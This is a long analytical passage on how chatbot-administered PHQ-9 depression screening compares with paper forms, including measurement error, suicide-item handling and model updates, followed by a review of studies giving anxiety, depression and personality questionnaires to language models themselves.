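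For a chatbot like HopeBot, this scatter is a bigger problem than the average shift. HopeBot's average shift is probably no more than half a point. If that meant half of its users scored one point too high, it would add only three positive results in the table. But a person's HopeBot score can differ from their score on the form by about four points either way. A clinic could ask everyone who scores from 6 to 13 with the chatbot to fill in the form as well, but the form takes only two or three minutes, so the clinic might as well give it to everybody.

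### Whether a patient has improved

A patient might score 12 with a chatbot in March and 8 on a form in June. If the chatbot adds two points, the patient would have scored 10 on the form in March, so only two points of the four-point drop are improvement. If the patient had instead scored 12 on the form in March and 8 with the chatbot in June, the June form score would have been 6, and the improvement would be six points rather than four.

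If a chatbot shifts every score by the same amount, using it both times leaves the difference between the scores unchanged, but can still distort other measures of progress. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, Patient Health Questionnaire-8* that an American quality standard defines response to treatment as a drop of at least 50% and remission as a score below 5. A patient who goes from 14 to 7 on the form has responded. If the chatbot adds two points each time, the scores are 16 and 9, a drop of only 44%. A patient who scores 4 on the form is in remission, but would score 6 with the chatbot and miss the cutoff.

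Two scores can also differ because of random error. The minimal detectable change is the smallest difference that such error would rarely produce. Wang's team estimated it from the answers of 42,548 people in 94 studies, using two formulas:

error in one score = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × error in one score

The √2 accounts for the error in each of the two scores, and the 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. With the studies' average standard deviation of 5.29 and reliability of 0.84, the error in one score is 2.1 points and the minimal detectable change is 5.9. Calculating the change for each study and then pooling the results gave 5.72. Since PHQ-9 totals are whole numbers, a patient's score has to change by at least 6 points to exceed measurement error.

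The patient's apparent drop of 4 points is therefore too small to show real change with 95% confidence, or even with 90% confidence, which requires 4.79 points. It meets only the 67% threshold of 2.92 points. The 2-point drop that remains after correcting for the chatbot meets none of these thresholds.

Wang and colleagues found that the threshold rose by about 0.4 points for every additional 10% of participants with major depression. They suggest that England's Talking Therapies service, which currently uses a threshold of 6 points, could use 7.

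Two British studies estimated the smallest improvement that matters to patients at 1.7 to 3.7 points. So a two-point shift is about as large as an improvement some patients would value, but it is much too small to detect in one person.

A shift smaller than the minimal detectable change can still make a change in score misleading, because it adds to the random error. If errors follow a bell curve, an unchanged patient has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to improve by more than 5.72 points. The chance is about 10% if the first score comes from a chatbot that adds two points and the second comes from a form.

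Averaging scores across a group largely cancels out the random errors but not the shift. If a clinic used that chatbot at intake and the form at discharge, 500 patients whose symptoms had not changed would show an average improvement of close to two points. The clinic could easily mistake this for successful treatment.

### Detectable change for a chatbot

A chatbot needs its own minimal detectable change, because its scores may contain more or less random error than the form's. Perla's Cronbach's alpha was 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the form among the same people. If total scores in both formats vary as much as they did in Wang's studies, these alphas give minimal detectable changes of 6.4 points for Perla and 5.1 for the form.

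This calculation can be badly misleading for inferred scores. Lin's language-model raters had a median alpha of 0.91 on the PHQ-8, which would imply a minimal detectable change of about 4.2 points, lower than the form's 5.51. But a rater with a high alpha could still give the same person a quite different score the next time. Testing for this would require scoring the same people twice while their depression was stable, ideally from two separate conversations.

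Wang and colleagues also used alpha, because few studies repeat the PHQ-9 at a suitable interval. They note that the test-retest reliability of forms averaged 0.82 in eight other studies, close to their alpha of 0.84, so the 6-point threshold seems sound for forms. Their studies date from 2018 or earlier, but they argue that the later spread of remote questionnaires should make little difference. They cite the pooled comparison by Harel and colleagues, which included no chatbots.

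HopeBot's limits of agreement are narrower than the 5.72 points for two forms, but this doesn't show that it is as good as a second form, because its users could remember their earlier answers.

### Item 9

Clinicians read item 9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, separately from the total score, so an error of even one answer option on that item can matter a lot.

Psychiatric News (2013) reported that, among depression patients in Washington state and Idaho, about 0.4% of those who answered "not at all" on item 9 attempted suicide or died by it within a year, compared with 4% of those who answered "nearly every day". Among American veterans, *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* found a 75% higher risk of suicide for those who answered "several days" than for those who answered "not at all". A chatbot that records "not at all" for a patient who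 means "several days" therefore understates that patient's suicide risk.

Item 9 misses many people even when the interview format causes no problems. In the same study, 71.6% of the veterans who died by suicide had answered "not at all" to it on their latest PHQ-9. False alarms are also common, which is one reason researchers often use the PHQ-8, which omits it.

High overall agreement with the form is weak evidence that a chatbot works well for the PHQ-9 item about thoughts of death or self-harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients report such thoughts on the form, and a chatbot misses 5 of them and wrongly flags 10 other patients. It agrees with the form for 98.5% of patients but misses one disclosure in ten. Perla and the form agreed on this item for 91% of 108 participants, so about 10 people gave different answers. The percentage doesn't show how many of those were missed disclosures.

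Testing whether a chatbot misses disclosures takes a large sample. If it catches all 30 disclosures in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. If 5% of participants disclose, finding 30 who do would take 600 participants.

### Item 9 in different formats

The evidence from ordinary formats is mixed. Harel's team found that item 9 behaved much like the other items in every format, but young Australians reported suicidal thoughts more often on the web than by telephone. *A Comparison of Psychometric Properties Between Internet and Paper Versions* tested two other depression questionnaires with clinic patients. The patients reported less suicidality online than on paper on the BDI-II, but not on the other questionnaire. An earlier study by the same researchers found no such difference on the BDI-II, so the later result may be due to chance.

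In *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality*, Sattler, Dunn and colleagues studied 33 primary care clinics in Northern California. Patients received an electronic questionnaire up to three days before a visit, and staff gave it during the visit to those who hadn't completed it. The researchers reviewed the records of 1,683 patients who reported any thoughts of death or self-harm on item 9.

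| | Completed before the visit | Completed during the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who reported such thoughts | 826 | 857 |
| Average PHQ-9 total | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| Later had a standard suicide risk assessment | 82.9% | 66.9% |

Sattler and colleagues suggest that patients may be more honest away from the clinic. The higher average total among patients who answered in advance fits this explanation, but patients weren't randomly assigned, and the two groups differed in age, ethnicity and insurance. By the published counts, thoughts of death or self-harm were also reported less often in advance, on roughly 0.7% of about 119,400 questionnaires, compared with 1.3% of about 65,300 completed during visits. This comparison is crude, because many patients got the full questionnaire only if they screened positive on a two-question version. Still, the study is poor evidence that people disclose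 more in advance.

Sattler's study is better evidence about how clinics act on the answer. The software showed high-risk patients crisis resources immediately and alerted their doctors. Sattler's team thinks the alert gave doctors time to plan a proper assessment, which would explain why more patients received one.

The records showed no suicide attempts between questionnaire and visit. This is reassuring, but we would expect fewer than one attempt in three days even if all 826 patients had the 4% yearly risk reported for people who answer "nearly every day", spread evenly over the year.

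### What a chatbot does with the answer

*Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* describes three chatbots that reported PHQ-9 results differently. IGOR sent the patient's total to a clinician, Marcus showed the user only a total, and Perla gave a total, a risk status and links to help. A total alone doesn't show how someone answered item 9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm.

HopeBot looked for keywords that suggested a crisis, including references to self-harm. When it found one, it interrupted the session, gave a prewritten supportive message and directed the person to local services, such as Samaritans in Britain. Using prewritten text prevents the language model from improvising a reply to someone who may be in crisis. But a keyword search can flag "I've never thought of hurting myself" and may miss "they'd manage fine without me". People who learn that an honest answer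 interrupts the chat may also be less honest next time.

A safer design would show item 9 exactly as written and have the person tap an answer. Gwaltney, Mundt and colleagues describe a similar automated version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, in which people hear recorded questions by telephone and answer by pressing keys. If someone mentions self-harm earlier in the conversation but then taps "not at all", the chatbot should report both the earlier mention and the answer.

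The clinic must also decide who receives alerts overnight and how quickly they should respond. Giving the patient a helpline number is useful, but it doesn't notify their doctor.

### When a format becomes a different questionnaire

ISPOR, a professional society for health outcomes research, published recommendations in 2009 for moving questionnaires from paper to electronic devices. Its task force matched the evidence required to the size of the change:

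- **Minor changes**, such as asking people to tap an option instead of circling it, call for interviews with a few users to check that they understand the questions and can use the device.
- **Moderate changes**, such as reading the questions aloud, call for a direct comparison of the two formats, with random assignment to a format or to an order.
- **Substantial changes** to the questions or answer options call for full testing, as for a new questionnaire.

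The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar view in its 2009 guidance on patients' self-reports in drug trials. It said that new evidence may be needed when a questionnaire moves from paper to electronic format, or when its wording, answer options or recall period change. The guidance concerns claims on drug labels, so it doesn't bind a clinic that uses a chatbot for screening, but the reasoning applies there too.

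Neither document covers software that words a question differently for each person. By ISPOR's logic, a chatbot that displays the original items and options is still giving the PHQ-9, even if it arranges them differently. One that also explains the items needs at least a direct comparison with the original form. If a language model replaces the items with its own questions, or infers the answers from a conversation, the result is a new measure that uses the PHQ-9's scale. It might measure depression better than the form, but its developer can't assume that 10 is the right cut-off or that 6 points is a reliable change.

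### After a model update

*Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* limits its findings to GPT-4o. This limit is justified because a newer model might score an answer like "maybe sometimes" differently, explain items more often or sound more sympathetic, any of which could shift scores. Even running the same model in compressed form changed about a fifth of the screening decisions in Lin's study. Updating the model between a patient's two assessments creates the same problem as switching from chatbot to form.

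A developer can test part of this cheaply by keeping a set of old conversations and having the new model score them again. This shows changes in how the model sorts replies, but not in how it interviews, because the people in those conversations were answering the old model's questions. To test the interview, the developer could randomly assign new users to the old or new version. If totals vary as much as they did in Wang's studies, the test would need about 440 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift, so the developer needs to plan it before the old model is withdrawn.

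The FDA lets manufacturers of AI software regulated as a medical device describe planned updates in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. Developers of a PHQ-9 chatbot could do the same, whether or not it counts as a medical device. The chatbot should also store the model version and the prompt with every score, so that a clinician can see whether either changed between two visits.

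### Evidence for each format

The evidence a chatbot needs depends on which of the four formats it uses.

| Format | Before screening | Before follow-up | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | A randomised comparison with a web form | A check that repeated scores vary no more than the form's | A check that items and answers are displayed and recorded correctly |
| Sorted replies | The same, plus a comparison of single items, especially for vague replies | The chatbot's own minimal detectable change | Saved replies scored again |
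| Clarifying model | The same, plus a comparison of both formats with clinical diagnoses | Its own minimal detectable change, with the same version both times | Saved replies scored again and a randomised comparison of versions |
| Inferred scores | Clinical diagnoses and a cut-off set with local patients | Evidence that scores change when the same person's depression changes | Both kinds of evidence again |

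Any chatbot that reports on item 9, which asks about suicidal thoughts, needs a separate count of missed disclosures and false alarms, and a tested procedure for responding. An inferred total can't replace that question, so a service that relies on inferred totals has to ask it directly.

Inferred scores are hardest to justify for follow-up. The Ash study compared different people's scores at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether a person's inferred score falls as they recover. If its model keeps pulling scores towards the middle as someone improves, a patient who goes from 22 to 4 on the form will appear to have improved much less than that.

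## Anxiety and depression questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have also given depression and anxiety questionnaires to chatbots. A person who ticks "several days" can think back over the past two weeks, but a language model at the start of a new conversation has no record of those weeks. Its answer can't be an estimate of how many days a problem occurred, so it must come from the model's training and the text of the conversation, including the researcher's instructions. The way researchers ask could therefore matter much more for a model than for a person.

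### The chatbots of 2022

Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mental Health Assessment for the Chatbots*, rewrote the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and questionnaires about alcohol and empathy as dialogue. The tiredness item became "How often did you feel tired or have little energy?", which, like Perla's wording, leaves out "bothered by". They told each chatbot to choose one of the listed options, but it could still reply with anything, so hired annotators matched the replies to options.

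Shan and colleagues tested four chatbots: Blender, DialoGPT, Plato and DialoFlow. All four were trained largely on Reddit discussions and then on the same set of example dialogues. Each chatbot answered the questionnaires 50 times with a new conversation for every question, and 50 times with all the questions in one conversation. Average PHQ-9 totals ranged from 14.1 to 18.6, and average GAD-7 totals from 11.5 to 15.5. The researchers concluded that all four chatbots had severe mental health issues, and suggested that developers had neglected this risk when choosing the training data.

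A chatbot that picked its answers at random would have scored in much the same categories. Random choices among 0, 1, 2 and 3 average 1.5 per item, which gives 13.5 on the PHQ-9 and 10.5 on the GAD-7, both in the moderate range. It would also average 2 out of 4 on the alcohol questionnaire, a positive screen, and 32 out of 64 on the empathy questionnaire, where anything under 45 is below average. Most of the actual totals were somewhat higher than random answers would give, so the replies leaned towards frequent symptoms. But the lowest PHQ-9 average, 14.1, is within the range that chance could produce over 50 runs.

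The scores also depended on how the team handled unusable replies. One chatbot, for example, answered the question about appetite by saying it had felt comfortable while travelling. The team replaced such replies with the chatbot's average score on that question. When DialoGPT answered the PHQ-9 in a single conversation, the team replaced between 20% and 28% of its answers. Shan and colleagues report that scoring unusable replies as the healthiest option instead changed the totals only slightly, but it should have lowered DialoGPT's total in that conversation by about four points, from moderately severe to moderate.

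Putting all the questions in one conversation raised DialoGPT's PHQ-9 average from 14.1 to 17.4 and lowered DialoFlow's from 18.6 to 15.5. The two formats therefore did not measure a single level of "depression" in either chatbot.

Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) studied 88 models, including many that couldn't hold a conversation, in *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-trained Language Models*. They turned questionnaire items into pairs of sentences and measured how strongly each model rated the second as following from the first. One pair, from another questionnaire, was "People whom I counted on fail me" and "It always happens to me". The team reported that anxiety and depression scores rose together across models, as they do in people. These scores measure how a model connects statements and involve no self-report.

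### One question at a time, or all at once

The most detailed study of recent models is PsAIch, short for "Psychometric AI Characterisation". In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. They released a first version in December 2025 and added controlled experiments in July 2026.

In the first part, the researcher played the therapist and promised to keep the model "safe, supported and heard". The researcher asked open questions about early years, relationships, self-criticism and the future, taken from a list written for human clients. The models then answered more than 20 questionnaires, still in the role of client. These included the GAD-7 and two depression scales, the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale and the Geriatric Depression Scale, but not the PHQ-9. On the Edinburgh scale, a score of 10 or more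 out of 30 may indicate depression. On the geriatric scale, 11 to 19 out of 30 counts as mild depression and 20 or more as severe.

The researchers gave each questionnaire once with one item per turn and once with all the items in a single message.

| Version | GAD-7, one item per turn | GAD-7, all at once | Edinburgh, one item per turn | Edinburgh, all at once | Geriatric, one item per turn | Geriatric, all at once |
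|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

A third version of ChatGPT, called Instant, scored 0 on the GAD-7 even with one item per turn.

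The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests* reported that all three models met or exceeded the cut-offs for several syndromes at once. For ChatGPT and Grok, this result depends on which version answered and how it received the questions. With extended thinking, ChatGPT's GAD-7 result fell from moderate anxiety to none when it received the whole questionnaire in one message, while Gemini Fast's score rose from 7 to 16. In people, the PHQ-9's format has almost no effect on how its items work.

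Khadangi and colleagues attribute the zeros to test recognition, because ChatGPT and Grok often identified a questionnaire when they saw it whole. But Gemini often kept reporting symptoms after identifying the questionnaire, so recognition doesn't always lower scores. Another difference between the formats is that a model given one item per turn can be influenced by its earlier replies, while a model given the whole questionnaire at once can settle on one approach to all the items.

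Khadangi and colleagues don't say how many runs each score represents. Every score in the table is a whole number, which is consistent with one run per score. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the difference between a 7 and a 0 is due to chance. Their later experiment suggests it could be a lot. Both Grok versions scored 7 in the table, but when the researchers used a similar warm therapist in 25 new sessions, at least five of the ten Grok sessions scored 10 or more. Updates to Grok between the two experiments could also explain some of that difference.

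Claude declined the client role. It repeatedly said it had no feelings, refused to treat the questionnaires as a measure of its own experience, and turned the conversation back to the user's wellbeing. The high scores therefore come only from models that accepted that role.

### Four interviewer styles

The controlled experiment on the GAD-7 is much stronger evidence. It covered five product versions: ChatGPT Instant, ChatGPT Thinking, Grok Expert, Grok Fast and Gemini Flash. Each version went through five sessions with each of four interviewer styles, for 25 sessions per style. Each session began in a new conversation with memory switched off. In every style, the interviewer asked the same 13 open questions, including "What do you avoid thinking about?", then gave the GAD-7 one item at a time in its usual wording.

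The last two columns show the average number of emotional themes and of technical themes per answer to the open questions. Emotional themes include shame and fear of replacement, and technical themes include training and built-in limits.

| Style | Role given to the model | Average GAD-7 | Sessions scoring 10 or more | Emotional themes | Technical themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Client | 13.1 | 20 of 25 | 1.78 | 1.99 |
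| Cognitive therapy | Client | 14.0 | 24 of 25 | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | Respondent | 0.04 | 0 of 25 | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Boundary-setting | Itself, with permission to deny feelings | 0.00 | 0 of 24 | 0.27 | 2.74 |

The neutral average of 0.04 amounts to a single point across 25 sessions. One boundary-setting session has no score because the model declined to answer any of the seven items. Chance is not a plausible explanation for differences this large.

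After the last item, the interviewer asked whether the model had recognised the test. The models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so differences in recognition can't explain why two styles produced moderate anxiety and two produced none. Recognition may still affect the answers, because a model that recognises an anxiety questionnaire could answer as an anxious client in one setting and as a machine without symptoms in another. Asking only at the end also doesn't show whether the models recognised the test from the first item.

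Khadangi and colleagues attribute the gap to the interviewer's "relational stance", but the styles differed in more than warmth. In both high-scoring styles, the model was told that it was a client talking to a therapist. In the cognitive therapy style, the interviewer also asked the model after every answer to find a part that sounded like "a global negative belief", which assumes that one exists. In the neutral style, the model was called a respondent, asked for shorter answers and discouraged from adding extra narrative. In the boundary-setting style, it was told to say so clearly if presenting itself as having feelings or symptoms would be misleading, and a model that follows that instruction will almost inevitably score 0.

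Another of their experiments suggests that the therapy setting matters more than the interviewer's warmth. It paired a warm or restrained interviewer with either a therapy session or an ordinary autobiographical interview. The therapy setting increased the number of themes in the answers by about half a standard deviation. Warmth slightly reduced the number overall, and greatly reduced it for Gemini. The experiment didn't include the GAD-7, so the effect of warmth alone on those scores remains unknown. The obvious test would be to give the GAD-7 with a restrained interviewer who still addresses the model as a client.

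The result is useful for testing mental health chatbots, whichever part of the instructions produced it. A company that tests its chatbot with a neutral interview will find no talk of distress, but the same chatbot may describe itself as ashamed and afraid to a user who treats it kindly and asks how it feels. Khadangi and colleagues therefore recommend testing such chatbots in long, warm conversations, including some in which the user plays the therapist.

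### The themes behind the scores

Khadangi and colleagues argue that each model draws on a stable set of themes about its training, and that the setting determines whether the model expresses them as emotion or as technical description. They call this an "alignment conflict schema", a pattern organised around the tension between being useful, being evaluated and being constrained. They don't claim that the models suffer.

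In the therapy transcripts, for example, Gemini compared its early training to waking up in a room with a billion televisions on, and called the people who trained it with human feedback "strict parents". Grok described hitting "invisible walls". ChatGPT described refusing a request as a rupture in its relationship with the user. None of the prompts mentioned trauma or presented training as punishment.

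To measure this, the team marked each answer for eleven themes, including training, shame, replaceability, constant self-monitoring, limits, and worth that depends on usefulness. The index for a session is the number of times any of the eleven appeared. The coders didn't see which condition an answer came from, although an answer full of disclaimers, or one about "the model" in the third person, would often have revealed it. Khadangi and colleagues report no measure of agreement between independent coders.

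They then tested whether the themes depended on the conversation so far. In 100 sessions, the model could see all its earlier answers. In another 100, the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, so the model saw only the instructions and the current question. The index was 0.13 standard deviations higher with the history than without it (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). This rules out a large average effect but not a small one. The effect varied between versions, and the increase was clearest in Grok Fast.

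This is good evidence that the themes don't need a long conversation to develop. The team also points out that first answers contained an average of 2.33 themes whether or not the session kept its history. That comparison adds no evidence, because a first answer has no earlier conversation in either condition, so the averages should match apart from chance.

In a separate experiment, the interviewer contradicted the model after the fifth question. The interviewer told it to accept as authoritative a summary in which it described its operation in technical terms, felt no shame or fear, didn't see evaluation as punishment and didn't expect to be replaced. The index was 0.29 standard deviations higher than in uninterrupted sessions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

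Khadangi and colleagues acknowledge that the correction mentioned shame, punishment and replacement, which may have kept those subjects in the conversation. The index also measures persistence imperfectly because it counts technical themes as well as emotional ones. A model that accepted the correction and switched from shame to a factual account of its training could have kept the same total.

### Playing a client

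The simplest alternative explanation is role-play. The model is given the role of a therapy client, and its training text contains many examples of how clients talk and answer questionnaires. On this view, a GAD-7 score of 13 describes the character the model is playing rather than any anxiety of the model's own.

Other research shows that models readily answer in character. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, gave the PHQ-9 to nine models 2,500 times each. This may be the largest collection of PHQ-9 answers from language models, but the models answered as assigned characters, not as themselves. Each prompt gave the character a randomly chosen gender, age, occupation, family income, parental education and set of personality traits. It also assigned levels of depression, anxiety and stress. Half of the characters had no symptoms, 20% had depression,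 20% had anxiety and 10% had stress.

A prompt might describe an unemployed woman of 43 with high neuroticism and high depression, and the PHQ-9 score would reflect the model's prediction of how such a woman would answer. De Duro and colleagues say they don't attribute mental states to the models. They wanted to learn how the scores relate to the written explanations that accompanied each answer.

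Even with an assigned character, the score depended heavily on which model played it. The published prediction errors imply that, for characters drawn from the same mix, PHQ-9 totals had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for a version of GPT-OSS with its safety training removed and about 11 points for Qwen3 4B Instruct. The highest standard deviation possible on a 27-point scale is 13.5, so Qwen must have given many characters scores near 0 or 27.

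Models playing patients also differ from real patients in a way that may help identify role-play. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated patients with 1,188 real people whose GAD-7 totals were between 12 and 19. Six GPT models reported all seven symptoms in every response, but only 47% of the real people reported all seven, or 50% to 59% after matching them to each model's totals. Real anxiety is usually more uneven. For example, someone may worry constantly without being restless.

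In PsAIch, the two client styles raised scores on every GAD-7 item, with the highest answers on worry and trouble relaxing. This pattern resembles that of the simulated patients, but the resemblance is only suggestive because averages can be high on every item even if individual sessions leave some symptoms out.

Khadangi and colleagues reject role-play as a full explanation because the themes also appeared when the models weren't playing a client. In one condition, the interviewer conducted a workplace-style performance review, and the index was at least as high as in therapy. In another, the models had to call themselves "the model" and avoid emotional language. Their answers no longer mentioned shame, but 60% still mentioned training.

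These results explain the themes better than they explain the anxiety scores. Mostly technical description persisted outside the client role. The emotional language and the GAD-7 scores largely disappeared in the neutral and boundary-setting styles, as expected if the models were role-playing. The team's summary of ten tests lists three as consistent with role-play, seven as unclear and none as inconsistent. It lists nine as consistent with the stable schema, but that hypothesis is flexible because it allows emotional language to appear or vanish depending on the setting.

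### Staying consistent with earlier answers

The models answered the GAD-7 after writing 13 long answers about themselves. If a model's earlier answers mostly describe a dread of making mistakes, answering "not at all" to the item on "feeling afraid as if something awful might happen" would contradict most of what it has written. A language model continues the text it has been given, so a higher answer is a more natural continuation.

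The experiment with new conversations doesn't rule this out, because it measured themes and didn't include the GAD-7. The themes do show some effect of earlier answers. They became slightly more frequent from question to question when the model could see its history, and slightly less frequent when it couldn't. Earlier answers can't have caused the decline, since the model couldn't see them, so the later questions probably drew out fewer themes, an effect that the history more than offset.

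Another condition gave a similar result. After the fifth question, the interviewer told some models to answer as if they had no access to the earlier conversation, although it was still visible. The number of themes per answer then fell by 0.67, but changed little in uninterrupted sessions. The difference was largest for Gemini, but this was based on only five sessions per condition. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that conversation history strengthens the pattern but doesn't create it. That seems fair for the themes, but history could have a much larger role in the GAD-7 scores.

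In a simple direct test, researchers could give the model the client role and a single GAD-7 item in a new conversation, without the 13 open questions, and repeat this for all seven items. If the total stayed near 13, the role alone would be enough to produce the score, whereas a fall towards 0 would mean that the score depended on the earlier answers.

### Themes that the questions invite

The stable themes may also reflect the questions more than the models. The question "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?" produced an average of 4.5 themes per answer, more than any other, and evaluation and usefulness are both on the list of themes. Other questions are about what the model is "for", what makes it cautious and what its "inner critic" tells it. Several prompts suggest pressure, failure and self-protection, though none suggests that training was traumatic.

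Some of the themes are also true of any commercial chatbot. A model that correctly explains that it learned from large datasets and has built-in limits has mentioned two of them, so any model that accurately describes how it works would have a fairly high index. This is why technical themes were most frequent in the boundary-setting sessions, where the models were most likely to deny having feelings.

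Themes appeared in very similar proportions across the three companies' models, with similarity scores between 0.947 and 0.971, where 1 means identical proportions. Khadangi and colleagues describe this as a shared structure with different accents. We would expect the same result if three systems with similar training answered the same questions about that training.

The differences between the models are harder to explain this way. Gemini's answers contained more shame, Grok's more evaluation and vigilance, and ChatGPT's more guarded descriptions of its limits, although the three received the same questions. Shame also appeared about as often when the researchers banned all mention of training (44.0% of answers, compared with 42.3%). Each model may therefore have a habitual way of describing itself, which could come from how its developer trained it to talk about itself and wouldn't require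 any lasting anxiety. Khadangi and colleagues suggest telling a model that it is a different company's product, which would show whether the habit comes from the model or from the name in the prompt.

### Predicting the scores in advance

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a test of such explanations. Before researchers treat a score as evidence of a state inside a model, they should ask other companies' models to predict the score from the same text. If the predictions are right, the score could simply be what any well-read observer would expect from the published literature.

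In a 2025 experiment, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored in the range for little or no anxiety when it received only the questions, and in the high range after reading about a traumatic event such as a car accident. A relaxation text then brought the score part of the way down. Schulz and Scheuber applied the test to this experiment by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B what a person would score after reading those texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes, although none of them reported knowing the study.

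A correct prediction doesn't prove that GPT-4 lacked an anxiety-like state, because a model with such a state would give the same answers. But it means that the scores can't settle whether GPT-4 had one. Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced similar states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had ruled out this explanation with a test. Language models coded the studies for the review, but two models from different companies largely agreed.

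Khadangi and colleagues didn't ask other models to predict their results. Researchers could show the four sets of instructions from the GAD-7 experiment to models that took no part in it and ask what a model would score under each. If the predictions are near 13 for a client and near 0 for a respondent, the PsAIch scores will be no better than GPT-4's as evidence of a state inside the model. Schulz and Scheuber estimate that such a test would take a few hundred model calls.

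## Whether a model's answers reflect lasting dispositions

The PsAIch scores changed with the role the interviewer gave the model, but the model could still have dispositions that other questions measure better. A disposition is a tendency to answer or act in a certain way that persists when irrelevant features of the situation change. Most research on dispositions in language models uses questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood).

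A questionnaire score is good evidence of a disposition if it passes three tests:

- **Irrelevant changes:** the answers stay the same when only the wording or the order of the options changes.
- **Structure:** the items group together as the questionnaire's theory predicts. A model that agrees that it worries a lot should disagree that it stays calm.
- **Behaviour:** the answers predict what the model does.

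The 2026 studies suggest that models do have recognisable habits, but that their questionnaire answers are a poor guide to them.

### Who the respondents are

Factor analysis identifies items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents, so it only works if respondents differ. Thousands of patients can fill in a PHQ-9 and provide that variation, but researchers who study a single model have to create it some other way.

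Researchers can ask one model the same questions many times. Its answers then vary because of chance in how it picks words and because of any changes to the prompt. If its ratings of worry and tension rise together across runs, the pattern describes how one model's answers fluctuate, much as a mood diary describes one person's ups and downs.

Researchers can also have the model play many characters and answer the questionnaire as each one. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues did this with PaLM, a Google model, and concluded that its personality scores were reliable and valid. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, objected that this is like asking one person to impersonate many people and then using the answers to validate the test. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure the model itself. Coherent answers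 from the characters show that PaLM had learned how traits go together in people, which is useful for simulating survey respondents but doesn't reveal PaLM's own traits.

Most of the 2026 studies treat each model as one respondent, as Reuben and colleagues did with their 88 models. This approach is the closest to research on people, but models from the same company share data and training methods, so 50 models may be far fewer than 50 independent cases. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, counted the small and large versions of a model as separate respondents, but acknowledged that what counts as an individual model is an open question.

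Some studies combine these approaches. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) had 25 models answer every item 30 times, but weighted the runs so that each model counted once. Otherwise the 750 sets of answers would have been treated as 750 separate respondents.

The choice of respondents matters because a trait that is coherent in one population can be absent in another. For example, neuroticism items might agree perfectly across the characters one model plays without showing how that model differs from other models.

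### Changes of wording and order

Early models' answers depended on details that shouldn't matter, such as how the options were labelled. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey and recorded the probability of each answer. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions gave nearly equal probability to every option. Models with that training varied more, but GPT-4's answers were closer to the American population's than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

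An even split may be a sensible response from a model asked about its sex or health insurance. The bias towards "A" is more damaging because it can make a model seem to hold an opinion that disappears when the options are reordered.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem with personality. They gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models a 300-item questionnaire, using three prompts that other researchers had used. ChatGPT's scores depended more on the prompt than on the trait being measured. Its average for openness was 4.48, 3.32 or 2.57 out of 5, depending on the prompt. With any one prompt, its averages for the five traits were much closer together. With the third, for example, all five lay between 2.47 and 2.68.

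They also reversed the scale in the third prompt, so that 5 meant agreement instead of disagreement. ChatGPT's average openness score went from 2.57 to 3.60, almost a mirror image around the midpoint of 3. ChatGPT may have kept picking the same numbers regardless of what they meant. But the average would also have flipped if its answers had kept their meaning and the published scores weren't adjusted for the new direction. The gap between the second prompt and the original third prompt is better evidence, because 1 meant agreement in both.

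These studies required models to choose an option. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Röttger and colleagues showing that such forced choices can differ from what models say when they can answer freely. This resembles the difference between a person ticking a box and talking to a chatbot, but models answer inconsistently even when choosing from fixed options.

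Schwager and colleagues then compared the size of such effects with the size of the effect a researcher wants to measure. They told 13 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to answer as five characters. They wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the character's description, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the labels on the options. Combining these gave 625 versions of each item for each character.

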